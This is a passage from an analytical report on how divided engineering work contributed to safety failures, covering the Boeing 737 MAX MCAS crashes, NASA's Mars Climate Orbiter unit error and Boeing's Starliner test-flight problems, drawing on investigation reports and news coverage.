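These studies of design work measured time, cost, defects or people's opinions, and none measured accidents or injuries. The only safety result Kuutila and colleagues mention comes from nursing, where time pressure was associated with worse patient safety only when burnout was also high.

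Defect counts are a poor measure of system-level safety. Nan and colleagues, for example, counted the defects that a company found in its final rounds of testing. Testers may never record an interaction hazard as a defect, because each part does what its specification requires. A rushed project might even record fewer defects because it did less testing. Most defects also could not hurt anyone. The studies give fairly good evidence that time pressure weakens checking, but the claim that this leads to accidents depends on reasoning and case studies. Because the studies mostly concern software, they may be more relevant to release pressure at AI companies, which a later section discusses, than to aircraft.

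For an individual accident, the project's records may be more useful. Investigators can compare the date each hazard analysis was last revised with the date of the last change to the equipment it covers. If the equipment changed later, somebody was probably relying on an outdated assumption. To blame the schedule, investigators would also need evidence that people skipped the revision to save time, since a team with plenty of time could have overlooked it too.

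## What went wrong in the design of the Boeing 737 MAX?

During flight testing of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2016, Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight-control software much more powerful, but the documented safety analysis covered only an earlier, weaker version. Faulty sensor readings later activated the more powerful version on two flights, and both aircraft crashed. The division of work helps explain why so few people noticed that the analysis was out of date, but Boeing employees had also planned to play MCAS down, and the company misjudged how quickly pilots would react to it.

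### New engines on an old airframe

In 2011, Boeing faced competition from the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's single-aisle airliner. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report that the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing decided instead to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737.

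The 737 dates from 1967, when passengers usually boarded by stairs and ground crews often loaded luggage by hand, so it sits close to the ground. The engines of the previous model, the 737 NG, had 17 inches of clearance, compared with at least 28 on Boeing's 787. To fit the MAX's larger engines, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. If that angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

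The first problem appeared in a steep, high-speed turn that every new airliner has to perform for certification. The control column's resistance slackened as pilots pulled back on it, but the FAA requires a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then chose software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high.

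Boeing also wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to switch to the MAX with no more than "Level B" training, which can be taught on a computer, without a flight simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that this was a design objective. In May 2013, he sent senior colleagues a list of 14 unresolved issues, including the risk that pilots would need more than Level B training, partly because MCAS had required a change to the autopilot.

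### How MCAS lost a safeguard

The New York Times reconstructed the later changes in a June 2019 investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Its reporters interviewed current and former Boeing and FAA employees, many of whom spoke anonymously. The first version of MCAS activated only when the aircraft exceeded thresholds for both angle of attack and G-force, the force that comes from accelerating or turning sharply. A false reading from an angle sensor therefore could not activate MCAS on its own, and a passenger flight would probably never reach the G-force threshold.

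The MAX first flew in January 2016. A few weeks later, the chief test pilot, Ed Wilson, and his co-pilot found that it handled poorly when it was close to stalling at low speed. They proposed using MCAS to fix this. Engineers removed G-force as a trigger because it is of no use at low speed, which left only the angle of attack. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Engineers also gave the software more power to move the stabiliser, because it needed this at low speed.

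Each of these changes had a sensible purpose, and one person with knowledge of the flights called the extension "a run-of-the-mill adjustment". Together, they let MCAS act during much more of a flight and push the nose down harder, and they allowed a single faulty sensor to trigger it by mistake.

Wilson and his co-pilot then tested two possible failures. In one, MCAS did not activate during a high-speed manoeuvre. In the other, it activated near a low-speed stall and then froze. They handled both easily, but they did not test what would happen if a faulty sensor activated MCAS during normal flight.

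### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a mechanic had fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor the day before. The sensor gave false readings on the aircraft's next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely.

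The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the stabiliser or the switches that had saved the flight. The next crew therefore didn't know that those switches had worked. MCAS pushed the nose of their aircraft down more than 20 times before they lost control.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. One of the plane's sensors had begun to give false readings after a normal take-off, and MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the crash.

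Poor maintenance may explain why Lion Air's sensor was faulty, but not why one faulty sensor could bring down an airliner. Investigators found that photographs supposedly showing the sensor's repair were of a different aircraft, and the FAA later closed the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor. Some commentators blamed the airlines, but three of the four pilots had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours each.

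### A safety analysis that stopped at Revision C

After the crashes, the FAA asked for an outside review of how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. A former chairman of the US accident investigation board led the team, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

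The reviewers found that Revision C of the written requirements for MCAS contained only high-speed values, as on a military tanker that already used a version of MCAS. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. But Boeing never updated its system safety assessment beyond Revision C, and the reviewers saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later software.

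Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it had decided that high speed was the critical condition. That reasoning would have been sound if only the speed had changed, but the low-speed version also had one trigger instead of two and more power over the stabiliser.

Boeing engineers also recorded many of their safety assumptions in internal documents called coordination sheets, rather than in the database that tracked the requirements those assumptions supported. The reviewers found no obvious way to prompt anyone to recheck these assumptions when the design changed. The charger team in the earlier bus example had the same problem when the battery team changed its cells.

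It is harder to show that schedule pressure caused this omission. Rick Ludtke, who worked on the MAX's cockpit, told the New York Times that the pressure on his group was "huge". The reviewers found spelling and grammar mistakes in some certification papers and thought these might be signs of a rushed process. But Boeing said it left the assessment unchanged because of a technical judgement, and engineers with plenty of time could have made the same one.

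### How the worst case hid a more likely one

Boeing had another chance to find the hazard in its "single and multiple failure analysis", which examined how combinations of failures would affect the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, the analysts considered only the case they thought was worst, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. They had already rated this combination catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS, because MCAS could not raise a rating that was already at the top of the scale.

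The mistake was to consider how severe the outcome would be but not how likely it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that the failures are independent. The probability that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is below the limit of 1 in a billion for a catastrophic event. If a single sensor can cause the same outcome, the probability is 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the limit. MCAS did not change the worst outcome, but it allowed a much more common failure to cause it.

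Angle-of-attack sensors do fail. In two FAA databases, the New York Times found hundreds of reports over three decades of sensors that were bent, cracked, badly installed or otherwise faulty. Birds, boarding stairs and mechanics' feet can damage them.

Boeing rated a false activation of the original MCAS "hazardous", so it had to happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly. The failure itself could then happen as often as about once in 10,000 flight hours. The reviewers objected that this was not standard practice. In their view, the FAA had intended the 1 in 1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for calculating whether a system was safe enough.

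### Many documents and few outside readers

At Boeing, each system team designed its system and assessed its safety. The reviewers could not establish whether an independent safety group coordinated the results. Boeing relied heavily on its test pilots, including the chief pilot, to judge the aircraft as a whole. The reviewers accepted this practice in principle but noted that it works only if the engineers have good information.

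No single document described MCAS completely. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of those for the 737 NG, so Boeing spread the description of MCAS across several of them. Nobody assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The analysis of a false activation also left out many of the other effects a faulty sensor would have in the cockpit, where other warnings could distract the crew from the moving stabiliser.

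The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while the details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's coordination sheets. The reviewers concluded that the FAA knew of MCAS, but that the information was so fragmented and went to such disconnected groups that its importance was hard to recognise. They believed that better-informed FAA specialists would probably have asked for a separate analysis of the stabiliser's new role. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

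The FAA also delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom only 24 were engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. It wasn't necessarily too small, because the FAA designed the system so that Boeing's staff would do most of the work. But the FAA had originally kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS for itself and later passed it to Boeing. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

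Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct conversation with the FAA. Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf were supposed to resolve difficulties inside the company first. They could contact the FAA to clarify how to meet a documented requirement, but they then had to submit a summary of the conversation. The reviewers found signs that some of these engineers were under undue pressure.

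### Who lacked the crucial facts

The table applies the earlier three-part test to four groups.

| Who needed the fact | What they did not know | Who knew it | The boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pilots who proposed the low-speed version | How the changes affected the safety of MCAS | Engineers who redesigned MCAS | Between flight testing and software design |
| Safety analysts | That MCAS used only one sensor | Engineers who designed MCAS | Between teams with separate documents |
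| The chief project engineer | That MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly | Engineers below him | Between levels of management |
| FAA officials who decided on pilot training | That Boeing was making MCAS more powerful and extending it to low speed | Boeing's MCAS engineers and the programme's leaders | Between Boeing and the FAA, and between offices within the FAA |

Fragmented design work is a good explanation for what the test pilots missed. They wanted a safe aircraft and had asked for the change themselves, so nobody had an obvious reason to mislead them. They tested the failures they thought of, but had too little information about the software to think of the one that occurred in both crashes.

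The evidence about the safety analysts is less certain. They told the New York Times that they would have acted differently if they had known about the single sensor, but they said this after 346 people had died. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that other people at Boeing did know. Engineers had questioned the reliance on one sensor in 2015 and had asked in 2016 whether pilots could counteract repeated activations. Colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and dismissed some of them. The division of work is not to blame in those cases, because the warnings reached other people, who misjudged them.

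Teal approved MCAS without knowing two of its most dangerous features. Like the officials at the top of NASA's launch reviews, he did not receive the technical detail. He had some information about MCAS, though, since his own list from 2013 included its possible effect on training. It was also his job to consider the whole aircraft, and he had the authority to ask how the software worked.

The FAA's training officials depended mainly on Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot. On 30 March 2016, he asked them whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The MAX's senior leaders had approved the more powerful version of MCAS hours earlier. Three FAA officials told the New York Times that they had heard about the original version but not the overhaul. The FAA agreed to Forkner's request because it believed that MCAS was fairly harmless and would rarely activate. Most MAX pilots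 did not learn that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

If Forkner knew about the new version and kept quiet, he concealed it, but if Boeing's engineers had not told him, he was another person left uninformed by the divisions within the company. His lawyer said that Forkner did not mislead the FAA and, based on what he had been told, "never dreamed" that such a failure could happen. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him of fraud. Prosecutors had not proved their case against him, but the verdict did not settle who at Boeing should have told the FAA.

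### The plan to play down MCAS

Evidence of deliberate concealment goes back to 2013, well before Forkner's email. At a meeting that May, Boeing employees discussed a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also adjusted the stabiliser. According to Boeing's record of the discussion, every "new buzzword" cost the company and its customers money through changes to manuals and training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests agreed to the plan.

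Boeing maintains that it never hid MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, a company lawyer wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name, and had called it new. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that it was technically part of the speed trim system, but they objected to how Boeing presented it. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that Boeing had described MCAS as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely.

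That description was more accurate in 2013, because MCAS still had two triggers and limited power. Boeing kept describing MCAS as an extension of speed trim after making it far more dangerous. Employees had chosen that label to save money, and it may have misled people who had no part in the choice.

The committee's most serious example is a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in its hazard assessment but never shared it with the FAA, airlines or MAX pilots. The FAA normally received only a summary of that assessment, so it may not have seen the result even if nobody chose to hide it. But people inside Boeing had the result and went on to give MCAS more power.

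Concealment is a strong explanation for what the FAA's training officials did not know, but it does not explain the ignorance inside Boeing well, because the company had no reason to hide the single sensor from its own safety analysts or its chief project engineer.

### Mistaken assumptions about pilots

Boeing could rate a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic only because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds, taking 1 second to recognise the problem and 3 to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move it 1.08 degrees in 4 seconds and 2.16 degrees in 8. If Boeing had assumed reactions as slow as the one in the 2012 test, it would have had to rate the failure as catastrophic, and the FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

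The assumption that pilots would respond within 4 seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took considerably longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. The FAA asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second, so a company that used the standard figure did not have to justify it.

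Boeing also concluded that several false activations of MCAS were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. On both accident flights, MCAS activated repeatedly while other alarms sounded.

The mistaken assumption that pilots would respond within 4 seconds is the strongest alternative to fragmentation as an explanation of the crashes. Even a single team with every document could have relied on that figure and approved the same software, but better-connected teams would have been more likely to question it. The 2012 result contradicted the assumption, and a specialist in human behaviour might have recognised the result's importance. But Boeing never identified MCAS as needing such scrutiny, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

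### Rules, costs and weak oversight

The MAX was legally a derivative, a modified version of an aircraft that the FAA had already approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for derivatives, which focused attention on each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, so the required review did not cover their crucial effect on MCAS.

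The FAA asked whether the MAX's changes, taken together, might require more than Level B training. Boeing answered that such a requirement had no precedent and that FAA guidance did not call for it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016, about two months before Boeing's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS.

The rules for derivative aircraft are partly an alternative to divided design as an explanation, because Boeing did not write them and a less divided company would also have had to follow them. But the rules also fragment the safety argument by splitting it into changed and unchanged parts. They did not prevent Boeing from doing a wider analysis than the FAA required.

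Cost pressure explains why Boeing modified an old aircraft, tried to avoid simulator training and wanted MCAS to seem unimportant, but it does not explain why this hazard remained in the design. Nearly every commercial project is under pressure to save money, and finding the hazard in 2016 would have saved Boeing an enormous amount. Cost pressure probably did harm mainly by giving employees a reason not to draw attention to MCAS, which made outsiders less likely to ask about the sensor.

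Another dispute over the MAX shows that oversight can fail even when experts recognize a danger. FAA specialists worried that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting Boeing's approach, but FAA managers accepted it anyway. The managers already knew of the objection, so sharing more information would not have changed their decision. The rudder cable played no part in the crashes, which involved MCAS. Had the FAA fully understood MCAS, its specialists would probably have objected, but their managers might still have overruled them.

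### The criminal case against Boeing

The courts have not settled how much of the failure was deliberate. The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading regulators about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance. In 2024, prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and it agreed to plead guilty. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that plea deal. The government negotiated a new deal in May 2025 that required no guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November.

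Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the agreement's terms as a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's safety, quality and compliance programmes. O'Connor said the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to block it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. Ryan's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026) reported on 1 September that the fund was about to start paying. Divided equally, the $444.5 million would come to about $1.28 million for each of the 346 victims.

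Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honesty with the FAA would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. His argument is plausible, since the crew saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed by cutting power to the stabiliser. But he is arguing for one side, and no jury has heard the charge against Boeing. Prosecutors defended the 2025 deal partly by arguing that a jury might acquit the company. Even a conviction would mainly have established what Boeing told the FAA, not why its engineers left the safety assessment at Revision C.

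### The redesign of MCAS

Boeing's repair made MCAS more like the original version by reducing its power and protecting it against a single false reading. The software now compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree significantly. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

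With these changes, safety no longer depends on a crew diagnosing a false activation within 4 seconds. FAA and European guidance already described fail-safe design techniques that the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought Boeing could have applied to MCAS, so the changes required no new technology. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again, an expense Boeing had tried to spare its customers.

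## Do other safety-critical programmes show the same failure?

The 737 MAX crashes had several causes besides divided work, and one aircraft cannot show which of them usually matter. Three cases from other programmes help because they are so different. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after two organisations read the same numbers in different units. Boeing's Starliner capsule malfunctioned on test flights in 2019 and 2024, the second time partly because of a danger engineers had known about for years. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars whose ignition switches could turn off the airbags, so hurry cannot explain most of the delay.

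### Mars Climate Orbiter: how the error built up

The orbiter was a weather satellite that would also relay signals from Mars Polar Lander. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it and operated it from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs planetary missions for NASA, managed the project and navigated the spacecraft. The orbiter left Earth in December 1998 and reached Mars on 23 September 1999, about 170 kilometres lower than planned. It either broke up in the atmosphere or flew on into an orbit around the Sun.

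The spacecraft kept itself pointing the right way with reaction wheels, flywheels that absorb unwanted rotation. Sunlight pressed unevenly on its single solar panel, so the wheels gradually spun faster, and small thrusters had to fire to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. To allow for this, the navigators needed to know the impulse of each firing, the force multiplied by how long it lasts.

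Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the impulse of each thruster firing and put it in a file for JPL. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software used pound-force seconds. One pound of force equals 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' program underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

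Suppose a firing delivered 10 newton-seconds, or 2.25 pound-force seconds. The file would contain the number 2.25, which the navigators' program treated as newton-seconds. It therefore left out 7.75 newton-seconds, more than three-quarters of the push. For a spacecraft of 629 kilograms, the orbiter's mass at launch, the missing part is a velocity change of about 1.2 centimetres per second. Even that small change moves the spacecraft about a kilometre a day, or more than 100 kilometres in 100 days.

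Navigators normally catch a drift like this because they track the spacecraft by radio and keep correcting their estimates. They rely on the Doppler shift, a change in a signal's frequency when its source moves towards or away from the receiver. The shift reveals motion along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, but these firings pushed the orbiter mostly sideways to that line. They also pushed it at right angles to its flight path and lowered the point at which it would pass Mars.

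The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. They later dropped the flips as unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators how this would affect the trajectory.

### What the navigators noticed

For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the files unusable, so the navigators relied on emails from Lockheed Martin about when the thrusters were firing and estimated the effects themselves. Usable files arrived in April 1999, and within about a week the navigators could tell that the figures understated the effect of the firings. They pursued the problem by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting anomalies, and nobody resolved it.

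As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways. The method that used only Doppler data consistently put the spacecraft closer to the planet than the others did. The navigators' estimates of its lowest altitude on the first pass also kept falling.

| Time | Lowest altitude on the first pass |
|---|---|
| Target for the course correction of 15 September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the following week | 150 to 170 km |
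| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Calculation after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The orbiter could survive at 80 kilometres, so even the last estimate before arrival looked tolerable. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the path but did not attempt it. Nobody had completed the necessary analysis or tests, and the automatic sequence for entering orbit left no time to send new commands. Changing the orbit might also have delayed the orbiter's work as a relay for the lander.

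On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and within two days the teams had found the unit error. The orbiter's own computer had used metric units correctly throughout the flight and had sent its calculations to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of these data until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have exposed the problem.

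### Staffing, communication and end-to-end tests

JPL was running three Mars missions at once, and only the team leader and one other navigator handled the orbiter before its arrival, so they could not provide round-the-clock cover. A separate team had done the navigation work during development. The operations navigators joined shortly before launch, so they missed the design reviews and the tests of the ground software. They assumed the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft whose symmetrical solar panels caused far less rotation.

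NASA's board found that the navigators had not communicated their concerns effectively to the spacecraft team or to management, and that the spacecraft team had not understood those concerns. It also found no evidence of an end-to-end software test, which would have followed the data from a thruster firing to the predicted course. In a later safety bulletin, NASA (2009) added that neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the interface specification.

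The board named the wrong units as the single root cause. NASA's draft rules defined a root cause as the first controllable act or omission in the chain of events, so it is almost always the original mistake, however many later checks also failed. But in *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, Tom Gavin, a senior JPL administrator, calls the loss "an end-to-end process problem" and says that one such error should not have destroyed the spacecraft.

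Gavin's view fits the evidence better. Lockheed Martin's software broke its specification, an ordinary technical error that a single team could also have made. The division of work explains why the error lasted nine months. The wrong unit was in Lockheed Martin's code and the symptoms were in JPL's tracking data. Nobody had a reason to hide anything, but the people on each side lacked the information to connect the two.

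Understaffing is a serious rival explanation. A third navigator might have had time to investigate the discrepancy in April. But if the extra staff had also believed that the spacecraft resembled Mars Global Surveyor, they might have looked in the wrong place.

There is less evidence about the schedule. The mission followed NASA's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" policy, which was meant to encourage innovation and productivity, but the board did not list deadlines among its eight contributing causes. Mars missions can leave only about every 26 months, when the planets are suitably placed, so a late project cannot launch a few weeks later. The four months of repairs to the files suggest that the ground software was not ready at launch. A deadline could therefore have delayed the discovery of the error, even if it had nothing to do with the choice of units.

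The board's immediate concern was Mars Polar Lander, which was already on its way to Mars. The board recommended checking the units of all data passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin. The lander crashed that December because of the stray signals from its legs, a hazard that checking units could not have revealed.

### Starliner's clock error in 2019

In 2014, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to develop separate spacecraft that would carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's initial contract was worth $4.2 billion. Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew in December 2019, without a crew, on an Atlas V rocket from another company, United Launch Alliance.

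Starliner was supposed to set its mission clock from the rocket, but it took the reading too early and the clock was off by about 11 hours, so the guidance software could not time the engine burn that would put the capsule into its proper orbit. The thrusters fired far too much, ten of them failed, and the capsule used a great deal of its propellant (NASASpaceflight, 2026). It could no longer reach the station, so Boeing brought it back to Earth after two days.

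The clock error prompted engineers to check the rest of the software while Starliner was still in orbit. They found a second fault, in the commands for discarding the service module, which holds most of the engines, before re-entry. The module's thrusters would have fired wrongly and might have driven it into the capsule. Engineers sent up a correction a few hours before landing. The review team that NASA and Boeing set up afterwards traced both faults to the design and coding of the software, and found that testing should have caught them.

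John Mulholland, Boeing's Starliner programme manager, told reporters in February 2020 that the company had tested the mission in segments. A complete simulation from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and engineers had thought it more logical to run many shorter tests. He denied that this was to save money. The simulated launch ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. If the simulation had continued to the next engine burn, engineers would have seen the capsule miss it.

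Testing in segments therefore hid the clock error. It explains the service module fault less well, because Boeing had tested the journey from undocking to landing. However, that test used an emulator (a software imitation) in place of the module's real propulsion controller, and the fault did not show. Both tests left a connection unchecked, the first between two phases of the flight and the second between the software and the equipment it controlled.

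Short tests are useful because engineers can repeat them with many variations. They are least reliable for anything that carries over from one phase to the next, such as the time, the remaining fuel or the heat in a thruster. In its 2020 report, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel blamed Boeing's failed mission on "fundamental" missteps in systems engineering and integration. According to R&D World, the panel also thought Boeing could have lost the vehicle because of these missteps.

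The 2019 faults only partly meet the three-part test for fragmentation. People who worked on the Atlas V would have known when its clock gave a valid launch time, and Starliner's programmers needed that information. But a programmer who had it could still have written the code wrongly.

### The thrusters on the 2024 crewed flight

Boeing planned another uncrewed flight for August 2021 but called it off after 13 of the 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut during the countdown. The capsule reached the station in May 2022, but three more thrusters failed during the flight. On 5 June 2024, Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it neared the station, five thrusters failed. For a time the capsule could not move forward to dock, and the crew had only limited control over its direction. Controllers and crew got four of the thrusters working again and completed the docking.

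NASA later sent Starliner home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in space. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. If the one remaining backup had failed too, a crew aboard would have died.

On 19 February 2026, NASA released the findings of an independent investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. This category covers the two space shuttle disasters, but The Space Review's *We failed them* notes that NASA had also just applied it to a research plane that landed with its wheels up and injured nobody.

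The investigators identified three root causes, all organisational. NASA had been too hands-off, Boeing had done too little systems engineering, and NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted greater risks.

Before a flight, engineers qualify each piece of hardware by testing it under conditions at least as harsh as those it will meet. Tests before Starliner's 2019 flight had shown that its thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. The 2024 thruster failures most probably happened because some of the oxidiser turned to vapour and Teflon seals in the valves deformed and restricted the flow. SpaceQ (2026) lists the thruster firings required by the guidance system as another factor. If this diagnosis is right, the failures resemble an interaction hazard, because the thrusters overheated only in the flight conditions that the rest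 of the spacecraft created. Work on the technical causes was still under way when NASA released the findings.

Boeing had bought much of the hardware from other companies. The investigators concluded that Boeing left gaps in qualification by not overseeing these subcontractors closely enough. Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* explains that engineers also trusted designs approved for other uses. A supplier can correctly qualify a thruster for the temperatures in its contract, but somebody else has to check that those temperatures match the ones in flight.

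NASA could not easily do that checking for Boeing. The programme's agreements did not let NASA teams comment during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve the comments they did submit. The investigation, as quoted in Zimmerman's *NASA on Starliner*, links this approach to gaps in end-to-end verification and interface management.

NASA required Starliner's propulsion system to be able to bring the spacecraft out of orbit after any two failures. The design had not met this requirement since early in development, but nobody identified the problem until shortly before the crewed launch. The available accounts do not suggest that anyone knew and kept quiet. The late discovery fits fragmentation particularly well, because checking the requirement meant looking at the whole propulsion system and counting the combinations of failures it could survive, which no supplier of a single part could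 do.

The thrusters are different, because information about the heat had reached people with the power to act. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it, and the investigators said this had mischaracterised how severe the danger was. NASASpaceflight quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that the earlier inquiries often stopped at the immediate cause of a failure, fixed that, or accepted the failure as unexplained. Boundaries may explain why nobody fully understood the thrusters, but flying without that understanding was a judgement.

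### Mistrust between NASA and Boeing

The investigators interviewed 66 people about how the two organisations worked together. They found that NASA's commercial crew programme, its space station programme and Boeing had overlapping authority, so it was unclear who decided what. Selective sharing of data increased the mistrust. NASA teams outside the crew programme felt excluded from important decisions, while people in the programme felt overwhelmed by outside advice.

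These tensions were worst while Wilmore and Williams were waiting in orbit. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one decided how the crew would come home. Technical teams said they had too little time to evaluate the data. Some participants felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes an unnamed employee: "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

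Managers lost that employee's knowledge because of how they treated disagreement. Everyone was already in the same meeting, so more meetings would not have helped. Selective sharing of data is closer to concealment, though the published accounts do not establish that anyone at Boeing deliberately hid a danger to the crew. NASA eventually decided against bringing the astronauts home in Starliner, so the doubters had some influence.

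### A launch that was always months away

In the five years before the crewed flight, Starliner was within six months of a scheduled launch for 41 months, about two-thirds of the time. NASASpaceflight reports more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. The investigators said that being so often close to launch caused stress and fatigue, damaged trust and restricted the programme for reducing risks.

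A project can be years late and still never seem to have time for a long test. Suppose requalifying a thruster takes a year and the launch is always five months away. Starting the test would always delay the launch, and managers can reject it each time. After three years of small delays, the engineers could have done the test three times. The project's total length is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on its engineers.

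Isaacman said he did not want to set "endless target launch dates" again. Starliner's next flight has nevertheless slipped from April 2026. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the capsule will fly in January 2027, carrying only cargo. Astronauts will have to wait until 2028 because the safety redesigns could take years, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

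### Was NASA's distance from the work to blame?

Robert Zimmerman, a space historian who favours private spaceflight, rejects the investigators' emphasis on NASA's hands-off contract. He points out that SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works, so he thinks NASA should stop buying from Boeing rather than supervise every company more closely. By February 2026, SpaceX had flown 13 crews for NASA and seven private ones.

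His comparison is good evidence that limited oversight does not by itself produce an unsafe capsule. But closer supervision might still have caught mistakes at Boeing that SpaceX did not make. SpaceX also builds its own thrusters, so it had fewer boundaries between companies to manage. With only two companies to compare, we cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effects of skill or management. SpaceX's record was not perfect either, since one of its crew capsules exploded on a test stand in April 2019.

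Isaacman divided the blame between Boeing, which built the spacecraft, and NASA, which managed the contract, accepted the vehicle and launched the crew. Boeing did not dispute the findings. It said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and changed its culture in line with the investigators' conclusions.

### General Motors and the switch that turned off the airbags

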